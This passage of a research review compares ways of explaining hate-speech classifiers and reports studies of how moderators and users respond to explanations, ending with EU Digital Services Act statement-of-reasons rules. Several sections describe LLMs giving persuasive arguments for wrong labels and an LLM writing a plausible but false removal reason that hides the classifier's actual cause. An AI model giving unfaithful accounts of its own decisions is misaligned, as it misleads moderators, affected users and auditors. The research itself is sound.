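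In a Hindi post that translates roughly as "Whoever feels offended, let them comment, dogs are allowed to bark," the annotators marked the words for feeling offended, dogs and barking. Of these, the LLMs identified only "dogs." Rehman and colleagues attribute the omissions to missing cultural knowledge. Taking the union of the words from both sources still leaves out any word that is missing from both.

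### Words an LLM names and words computed from it

The comparison is fairer when both sets of words come from the same LLM. The three studies that make this comparison most directly are not about hate speech, so their results are only indirect evidence about hate speech classification.

In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) used three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI), whether evidence supports a claim (FEVER), and which medical profession a biography describes (MedicalBios). They asked each model to name the important words and told it how many words people had marked. They also selected the same number of words using attention and, separately, gradients. Then they masked each set of words and counted how often the model's label changed.

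Before any further training, this test was nearly useless on e-SNLI and FEVER. Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B were so biased towards certain labels that masking the entire input changed fewer than 2% of their answers. The same would happen with a hate speech model that labelled almost everything hateful, since no explanation could score well. Fayyaz and colleagues therefore trained the models on each task and repeated the test. These are the percentages of labels that changed for Llama-3-8B after training:

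| Words masked | e-SNLI | FEVER | MedicalBios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model | 22.3 | 11.3 | 16.1 |
| Highest attention | 29.7 | 11.3 | 10.7 |
| Highest input × gradient | 46.0 | 14.0 | 18.8 |
| Random | 28.3 | 8.7 | 0.9 |
| Marked by people | 51.0 | 18.0 | 22.3 |

The best gradient method beat the model's own choice in all nine combinations of model and task. Attention beat it in five, tied in two and lost in two. The gap is large on e-SNLI, but on MedicalBios the difference between 16.1% and 18.8% amounts to about three biographies.

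On e-SNLI, masking the words the models named changed fewer labels than masking random words. This may be partly because the models sometimes named too few words, or words that weren't in the text, so the program had less to mask. The test therefore also measures how well a model follows instructions for listing words.

Prompting did better than input × gradient in one case that resembles ordinary use of an LLM for hate speech. Llama-3-8B was 83% accurate on MedicalBios without training, and masking the words it listed when prompted changed 36.9% of its labels, compared with 28.8% for input × gradient. The other two models showed the opposite result, so it is not certain that gradients do better than prompting for a model that classifies well from an instruction alone.

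In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT score every word in 100 sentences from film reviews, either before or after giving its verdict. They compared these scores with those from occlusion and LIME. When the verdict came first, comprehensiveness was 0.27 for both ChatGPT's scores and LIME, and 0.20 for occlusion. No method scored best on every measure, but the methods ranked words very differently.

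The test may have been too coarse to separate the methods. ChatGPT gave its confidence as a number, usually a round one, and often repeated the same number after a word was removed. When it scored the words before giving its verdict, the occlusion score was exactly zero for 82.6% of words. ChatGPT's own word scores were round too, with fewer than three distinct values in an average sentence of 18 words. The methods differed much more clearly in computing time, since LIME needed 183 runs and about 20 minutes per sentence, while ChatGPT generated its scores along with the verdict. However, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 92% without the scores to 88% when they came after the verdict and 85% when they came before it.

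Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, reached the opposite conclusion from Fayyaz and colleagues after testing newer models, including Gemma3-12B and Qwen3-8B, on film reviews and news articles about forced labour. Masking the words the models named reduced their confidence faster than masking words chosen by gradient-based methods, which often gave their highest scores to a marker at the start of the text or to items such as "Reuters" and "CNN".

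But the order of masking favoured the models' own words. The models' lists were unranked, so Brandl and Eberle tested the words on the model and masked those with the largest effect first, while the gradient-based methods had to use their own rankings. Masking the models' words in random order had a weaker effect. Brandl and Eberle also excluded texts that the models had misclassified, whereas Fayyaz and colleagues kept them. Brandl and Eberle's result shows that the lists contained influential words, but not that the models could identify the most influential ones.

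The closest test for hate speech comes from Wang and colleagues, who had Qwen3-4B pick words to explain its own predictions on comments that mention race. They counted a prediction as possibly biased if those words included an identity term. They compared this with a gradient method that flagged the half of the predictions with the highest scores on identity terms.

| How predictions were flagged | Average unfairness, flagged | Average unfairness, others | Correlation with unfairness |
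|---|---|---|---|
| Five words picked by Qwen3-4B | 3.55 | 1.49 | 0.104 |
| Five words picked by GPT-OSS-120B | 3.33 | 1.65 | 0.092 |
| Gradient score, top half | 5.02 | 0.09 | 0.194 |

The words that Qwen3-4B picked give some information about bias, but the gradient scores detect it much better. A far larger model did no better than Qwen3-4B at picking words for Qwen3-4B's predictions. These comparisons test bias detection, not whether the words explain the decision as a whole. In "I really can't stand women like you", an LLM should name "women" even if it treats all groups alike, so an identity term in its list is weak evidence of bias.

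None of the studies discussed here repeats Fayyaz and colleagues' masking comparison on hate speech or toxicity. Such a test would matter for work that treats one kind of explanation as a substitute for another. Muscato and colleagues, for instance, describe attention as a practical proxy for a language model's explanations of itself, but the two could differ considerably in Fayyaz and colleagues' tests. On MedicalBios after training, the words Llama-3-8B named matched human highlights with an F1 of 59.8, compared with 29.6 for its attention.

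### Which attribution method to compare with

The outcome also depends on how the researcher computes word scores. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) found that attention agreed best with human highlights on HateXplain, with a Token F1 of 0.60. On BullySent, which mixes Hindi and English, LIME agreed best, at 0.45, but removing the words it picked out had little effect on the classifier. Gradient methods were more consistently faithful across the two datasets.

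*LIME-LLM* (2026) reports a much worse result for LIME on HateXplain. LIME's ranking of words scored 0.336 on a measure where chance is 0.5, compared with 0.579 for integrated gradients. The paper attributes the low score to LIME's deletion of words, because a post often makes no sense without its slur. Its own method has an LLM replace the slur with a neutral word and scores 0.627. A related method that paraphrases the whole post failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the posts, possibly because the LLM's safety filters blocked the toxic text. Such filters would also stop an LLM from explaining the posts itself.

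### CC-SHAP

A written rationale may not quote any words from the post, so researchers can't always find its words in the post to mask. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) instead use a measure called CC-SHAP, which computes how much each input word contributes to the label and to the explanation, then checks whether the two patterns match.

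For each generated token t, they calculate a Shapley value φ for every input word j and divide it by the total size of all the values:

r_j^t = φ_j^t / Σ_i |φ_i^t|

This keeps the sign but puts the label and the explanation on the same scale. Averaging over the T tokens of the explanation gives one contribution per input word:

c_j = (1/T) Σ_t r_j^t

CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity between the contributions to the label, C(P), and those to the explanation, C(E):

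CC-SHAP = C(P) · C(E) / ( ‖C(P)‖ ‖C(E)‖ )

A value of 1 means the input words contribute in the same proportions to both, 0 means the patterns are unrelated, and negative values mean they tend to oppose each other.

The first row below shows the earlier Shapley values for the running example, 0.325 for "can't stand" and 0.525 for "women", divided by their sum. It assumes that "like you" contributes nothing. To keep the calculation short, the explanation has only two generated words, with invented contributions.

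| Output | "can't stand" | "women" | "like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label "hateful" | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| Explanation word "contempt" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Explanation word "women" | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Average for the explanation | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The similarity between the first and last rows is 0.45 / (0.73 × 0.64), or about 0.96. If the model's explanation instead described a personal quarrel, the averages might be 0.30, −0.05 and 0.65. CC-SHAP would then fall to 0.16, because the phrase "like you" would account for most of the explanation but none of the label.

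Parcalabescu and Frank call this self-consistency, and they argue that the usual tests of written explanations, such as planting a cue or corrupting a trace, measure only that. A faithful explanation should depend on the same input words as the label, so a low score counts against it. But a high score doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful, because the model could process the same words differently when producing the label and the explanation. CC-SHAP gets closer to the model's processing than a comparison of finished outputs, but it doesn't examine the internal computation. It also ignores what the explanation means, so "This post praises women" could score close to 1 if it drew on the right words in the right proportions.

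The study covered 11 LLMs and five tasks, none of them about hate speech, with 100 examples per task. Scores were low, ranging on e-SNLI from −0.11 to 0.18 for explanations written after the answer. The basic version of Mistral-7B scored −0.08 and the version trained to follow instructions scored 0.18. Larger models were not clearly more consistent. Results from other tests varied widely. For one Llama 2 model on e-SNLI, between 1% and 65% of explanations passed, depending on the test.

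CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per example, too long for a platform to run on every post. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) replaces SHAP with LIME, which needs less compute, and applies the same idea to tens of thousands of examples. A platform could use either version on a sample of posts to find explanations that depend on different words than the label does. Both versions have the weaknesses of deletion, which may be severe for posts whose meaning depends on a slur.

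### Comparing traces with attention

None of these studies compares reasoning traces with attention on the same hate speech model. Wang and colleagues considered models that reason step by step but left them out because attribution methods credited the label mostly to the reasoning and little to the post. In the running example, the label might depend mainly on the generated word "contempt", leaving a heatmap of the post almost blank.

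Turning off the reasoning trace would shift the scores back to the post, but it would also change what they explain. Huang and colleagues point out that the same LLM with a different prompt is effectively a different model. Attention scores from a run without a trace could therefore accurately describe that run but not how the model decided after generating a trace.

A better approach may be to follow the influence from the post through the trace to the label. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) does this for question answering and mathematics. In all 40 deletion tests in one set, its method identified influential sentences in the prompt better than standard attribution, by 11% on average. With a hate speech model, this could show whether the word "women" affected the label through a sentence in the trace about contempt or one about a quarrel.

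The comparison would also need a common test. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) notes that word scores can be added up but reasons can't, since several reasons may each be important yet redundant together. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) turns attributions into sentences to put them in the same form as written explanations. It then compares how well these sentences, a model's written rationales and its step-by-step reasoning help to predict the model's behaviour. Its task is question answering, but the design would work for hate speech. A researcher could give readers one explanation of the running example and ask them to predict the label after "trans people" replaces "women".

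Until someone runs such a test, the five kinds of explanation can only be compared on their general properties and on evidence from different models and tasks.

| Explanation | What it can express | Access needed | Cost | Implicit hate | Faithfulness tests | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | A positive share for each word | Model internals | Almost none | Marks words but can't state what they imply | Deleting words, changing the weights | A high weight on a word that had little effect |
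| Attribution | Each word's contribution, often for or against the label | Outputs for deletion, internals for gradients | One backward pass to thousands of runs | Splits a combined meaning into separate scores | Deleting or replacing words | Misleading scores from unnatural text |
| Model-chosen words | A list of words from the post | Text output | A few extra tokens | Can list the relevant words but not their implication | Masking the words and rerunning the model | Words a person would choose, whether or not they mattered |
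| Written rationale | The target, the implied meaning and a reason | Text output | A sentence or a paragraph | Can state the implication, but may invent one | Masking quoted words, swapping groups, CC-SHAP | A convincing reason that omits what changed the label |
| Reasoning trace | Steps, rules and competing readings | The visible trace, and control of generation to edit it | Dozens to thousands of tokens | Can work out the implication before the label | Cutting or corrupting the trace, planting cues, CC-SHAP | Steps the label didn't need, or an influence left out |

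## What explanations do for moderators and users

Moderators can usually judge a post by reading it, so an explanation helps only if it saves them time or shows them something they would have missed. It may also lead them to accept a wrong label.

### Professional moderators at Snapchat

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the few experiments with professional moderators. Each of 25 Snapchat moderators judged 2,400 English posts, 800 in each of three settings. They saw the post alone, the post with the policy rule it supposedly broke (a generic explanation), or the post with labelled highlights (a structured explanation). For "immigrants are parasites", the structured explanation marks "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. Like a heatmap, it uses only words from the post, but it also names each phrase's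 role.

Structured explanations saved moderators an average of 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the about 18 seconds they spent on each. That adds up to roughly 22 minutes per thousand posts. Generic explanations made no difference. Most moderators looked at them only when in doubt, presumably because they already knew the policy. Nine moderators were clearly faster with structured explanations and three were slower. Those three had all used structured explanations first, when the posts were still unfamiliar. In a survey afterwards, 21 of the 25 moderators preferred structured explanations.

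Calabrese and colleagues took the explanations from human annotations because the best available model reached an F1 of only 53%. To imitate a model's mistakes, they gave a fifth of the posts wrong explanations, and half of those posts were harmless. One harmless post reads "Women like me are scum? Shut up". The correct explanation marks "Shut up" as a rejection of the insult, and the wrong one omits that label.

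Wrong explanations did not significantly lower accuracy, but the experiment could have missed a small effect, and the moderators knew they were judging the post rather than the explanation. The experiment also didn't include explanations written by an LLM for each post, which might have been more useful than a policy rule or more misleading than a wrong highlight.

### Arguments for the wrong label

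In 2023, Wang, Hee and colleagues tested written explanations in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*. They took 100 tweets from HateXplain, 25 for each way that three workers could split their votes between "hateful" and "normal". They then had GPT-3 write one explanation of why each tweet was hateful and another of why it was not, so one of the two always contradicted the majority label.

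The researchers recruited 2,400 people in the US and collected three ratings for each combination of tweet and explanation, on a scale from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful). The table gives the average ratings. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the ratings without an explanation.

| Explanation shown | Non-hateful tweets | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Direct argument for "hateful" | 3.64* | 3.94 |
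| Direct argument for "non-hateful" | 2.73* | 3.57* |
| Step-by-step argument for "hateful" | 3.25 | 4.39* |
| Step-by-step argument for "non-hateful" | 2.69* | 3.81 |
| Both direct arguments | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Both step-by-step arguments | 3.13 | 4.11 |

Direct arguments for the wrong label moved the ratings by 0.48 and 0.39 points in the wrong direction. Step-by-step arguments for the wrong label had smaller, non-significant effects, so more elaborate reasoning was not more misleading. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had to invent convoluted reasons to defend a hateful tweet, and that readers noticed.

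Explanations could influence people even when they found them unconvincing. People rated the direct arguments that hateful tweets were harmless only 2.33 out of 5 for persuasiveness, yet rated those tweets less hateful after reading the arguments. For non-hateful tweets, they rated the direct argument for the wrong label more persuasive than the one for the right label (3.37 against 3.03). A platform therefore couldn't rely on moderators' ratings of explanations to find the misleading ones.

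In one tweet, a user suggests banning Nazis before worrying about that user's own tweets. Three people who saw no explanation rated the tweet 2, 2 and 4. Three others saw GPT-3's argument that the tweet is hateful because it plays down Nazi ideology. They rated the tweet 4, 1 and 4, which changed the majority verdict.

Wang and colleagues report that explanations caused people to misclassify about 20% of tweets. This figure is less reliable than the average ratings because it counts a tweet as misclassified whenever its majority verdict differed from that of raters who saw no explanation. Those raters were not necessarily right, and a new group of three might have disagreed with them even without explanations. Showing both direct arguments, for example, barely changed the average ratings, yet many verdicts still changed. A second group without explanations would have shown how many changes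 to expect by chance.

The experiment also had no group that saw only a label. Each one-sided argument made its verdict clear, so some people may have followed the verdict and ignored the reasons. Hu and Lee's annotators may have done the same.

### ChatGPT and implicit hate

Huang, Kwak and An (2023), in *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?*, gave ChatGPT 795 tweets that the Latent Hatred dataset labels implicitly hateful. ChatGPT classified 636 as hateful and either output "not hateful" or gave no clear verdict for the other 159. The researchers asked crowd workers to judge those 159 tweets and scored each answer as 1 for hateful, −1 for not hateful and 0 for unsure.

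| What the workers saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tweet only | −0.41 |
| Tweet and ChatGPT's explanation | −0.52 |
| Tweet and the dataset's human-written statement | 0.29 |

Compared with the tweet alone, the human-written statements moved the average by 0.70 and ChatGPT's explanations by only 0.11. The workers already tended to agree with ChatGPT, which left its explanations less room to change their minds. Huang and colleagues conclude instead that ChatGPT's explanations reinforce people's views, and that the human-written statements are less convincing because their average of 0.29 is closer to zero.

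The human statements were often only a few words long, such as "non-white people are enemies" for a tweet comparing two far-right labels. On a random sample of 100 tweets, raters found ChatGPT's explanations clearer (5.39 out of 7, compared with 4.68 for the human statements). Yet a short human claim about what the tweet implies was enough to reverse the average verdict, so a text doesn't need to be especially clear or detailed to change people's judgments. The experiment can't show whether these statements corrected a mistake or caused one, because that depends on whether the dataset's labels are right.

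### A sentence or a coloured word

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags "I love women." A heatmap with "women" in red shows the moderator an obviously harmless word, and she has to work out for herself why it might matter. A written rationale could give her a reason, such as that the post reduces women to objects of affection. It may also include claims about the poster's intentions that nothing in the post confirms or refutes. This is a good reason to expect a written rationale for a wrong label to mislead more than a highlight.

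The way an explanation is written gives readers little sign of a mistake. Liartis and colleagues asked 18 people from online safety organisations to rate explanations from the system that combines a vocabulary with an LLM on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Language and LLM | Content | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| English, Claude | 4.24 | 4.66 |
| English, Llama | 3.92 | 4.59 |
| French, Claude | 4.45 | 4.65 |
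| French, Llama | 4.40 | 4.66 |
| Greek, Claude | 3.35 | 4.12 |
| Greek, Llama | 3.19 | 4.04 |

The system produced more false positives in Greek, which Liartis and colleagues think partly explains the low content scores. They report that explanations of misclassified texts scored lower on content but could still be acceptably fluent. Some raters also said that explanations exaggerated how toxic a text was. The low content scores show that people can recognise a poor reason, but these raters knew the subject and had labelled texts for the study. A moderator who reads the explanation before forming an opinion may be easier to mislead.

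In *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked 283 people to judge 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as anti-Asian hate, six of them wrongly. Some saw LIME highlights, some saw a slightly edited version of the tweet that the classifier no longer flagged, and the rest saw no explanation. People were more accurate with highlights than with edited tweets, but the paper's main findings do not include an accuracy gain over no explanation.

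Highlights did make the work less unpleasant. Negative feelings rose by 1.70 points with highlights and by 3.42 without an explanation, on a scale with a range of 24 points. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people could look at the marked words without taking in the whole insult. That might spare moderators some distress, but they could also miss a "Shut up" at the end of a post. The edited tweets had a worse side effect, since people who saw them agreed more with anti-Asian stereotypes afterwards than people who saw no explanation.

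These studies show that written reasons can mislead people about hate speech, but they do not show that written reasons mislead more than highlights do. Wrong arguments influenced Wang's crowd workers, while wrong highlights had no significant effect on the accuracy of Calabrese's moderators, but the moderators' professional experience could explain that difference. Highlights can also mislead people about the model, as Pruthi and colleagues' manipulated heatmaps did.

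Research on fake reviews compares highlights and written reasons more directly. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), all eight participants were confused when they saw only the words that a classifier relied on. Some ignored the words, and others made up explanations unrelated to the model. When participants saw written descriptions of the language patterns behind the words, they could reason about them, and seven of the eight did not simply accept every description.

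Participants in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) wanted fewer highlights, with notes on why each word mattered. This is close to the structured explanations that Snapchat's moderators preferred. The participants also treated an explanation as a description of both the review and the AI's reasoning. If moderators do the same, an accurate statement about a post could make them wrongly confident that the classifier had used that reason.

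*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment on detecting deceptive text and found that even randomly highlighted words improved people's decisions. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's argument against using people's performance to measure faithfulness.

A researcher could compare highlights with written reasons on hate speech by showing three groups of moderators the same wrongly flagged posts with the same label. One group would also see highlights, another would also see a written reason, and the third would see only the label. Comparing the share of wrong flags each of the first two groups accepted with the share the label-only group accepted would show how much each format misled moderators beyond the label itself.

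### Arguments for and against

Showing both of GPT-3's arguments kept average ratings close to those given without an explanation. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea with 450 people in Germany, who had to report illegal posts and choose the law each one broke. The posts included hate speech, banned symbols and drug sales. One group received a single suggestion with a reason, another received arguments for and against several laws, and a third received no help.

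When the AI's advice was wrong, 46% of people with the single suggestion chose the right law, compared with 74% of those who saw arguments on both sides. When the advice was right, the figures were 86.7% and 82.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The interface also preselected the single suggestion, so the written reason may not have caused all the harm. According to the abstract, this kind of help can worsen users' own written reasons, but in the results the groups' reasons did not reliably differ in quality.

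Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used difficult science and mathematics problems on which half of the AI's answers were wrong. Their results imply these acceptance rates:

| Explanation | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 54% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 54% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
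| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Only the two-sided explanation reduced acceptance of wrong answers while raising acceptance of correct ones. The reasoning trace did better than the abstract suggests, since it raised acceptance of correct answers without changing acceptance of wrong ones. With only 25 people per group, the smaller differences may be due to chance. The participants couldn't easily solve the problems themselves, whereas a moderator can judge a post by reading it.

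Two-sided explanations take longer to read. In Wang's study, the step-by-step pairs averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who received them didn't scroll to the end. At about 240 words a minute, reading a pair would take over 40 seconds, more than twice as long as Snapchat's moderators spent on an entire post. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest saving this format for uncertain or high-risk cases, which seems sensible.

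### Users whose posts are removed

An explanation may be the only way for users to find out which rule their post broke. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) cites a survey of 907 Reddit users whose posts had been removed. Only 18% thought the removal was appropriate, and 37% didn't understand the reason for it. The paper also cites evidence that removal explanations guided users' later behaviour about equally well whether a person or a bot had written them.

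Generic text seems to be as unhelpful to users as it was to Snapchat's moderators. In its review of earlier research, *Who, Why, and How* (2026) reports that pointing users to general community guidelines makes moderation seem less fair, while transparent explanations increase trust. It adds that users who keep posting after an explanation may have accepted the rule or may just have learned to evade it. In hate speech moderation, faithful explanations in particular risk helping users evade the rules. If a platform reveals that its classifier reacted to one word, a hostile user can replace that word and repost the insult.

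### What Article 17 requires

Article 17 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires platforms to send users a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict a post. Under the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the statement must include the "facts and circumstances relied on in taking the decision" and, where applicable, disclose any use of automated means to detect the post or make the decision. The platform must also name the legal ground or the rule in its terms, and explain why the post falls under it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the statement as a tool to help users understand and potentially challenge decisions.

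These requirements don't expressly oblige a platform to explain how its classifier reached a label. Suppose a classifier removes "I love women" because of the word "women", and an LLM then writes a statement saying that the post demeans women as a group. The statement cites a real rule, discloses that the decision was automated, and includes every other element that Article 17 lists, but the user can't tell from the text that the reason is false.

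Whether such a statement would be lawful is less clear. The phrase "relied on in taking the decision" suggests that the platform must give the facts it actually used, not a justification written later. A 2025 complaint against Facebook, *Beschwerde Moderationsentscheidungen gegen Facebook Art. 17 und 24 DSA*, supports this reading, although it is a complainant's interpretation and not a ruling. In it, the German civil rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte argues that a statement must identify the disputed content and give enough detail about the facts that led to the decision.

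A platform could reply that Article 17 is about why the post breaks a rule, not about the classifier's parameters. This reply is stronger if a moderator made the final decision. If she read the LLM's reason, agreed with it and removed the post, the statement accurately gives her grounds, even if the classifier flagged the post for something else.

The complaint also cites paragraph 4, which requires statements to let users use their remedies effectively. A plausible reason may be enough for a single appeal. The user can argue that "I love women" doesn't demean anyone, and win without knowing anything about the classifier. But she would have no reason to suspect that the classifier flags every mention of women, and it would keep doing so after her post was restored.

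Regulators and researchers would struggle to find this fault from the statements alone. *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) explains that platforms' statements go automatically into a public database run by the European Commission. The database can show which grounds platforms cite, but if an LLM wrote a plausible reason for each removal, the wrongly removed posts would look like ordinary violations. To find the real cause, an auditor would need the posts and enough access to the classifier to test it with other groups.
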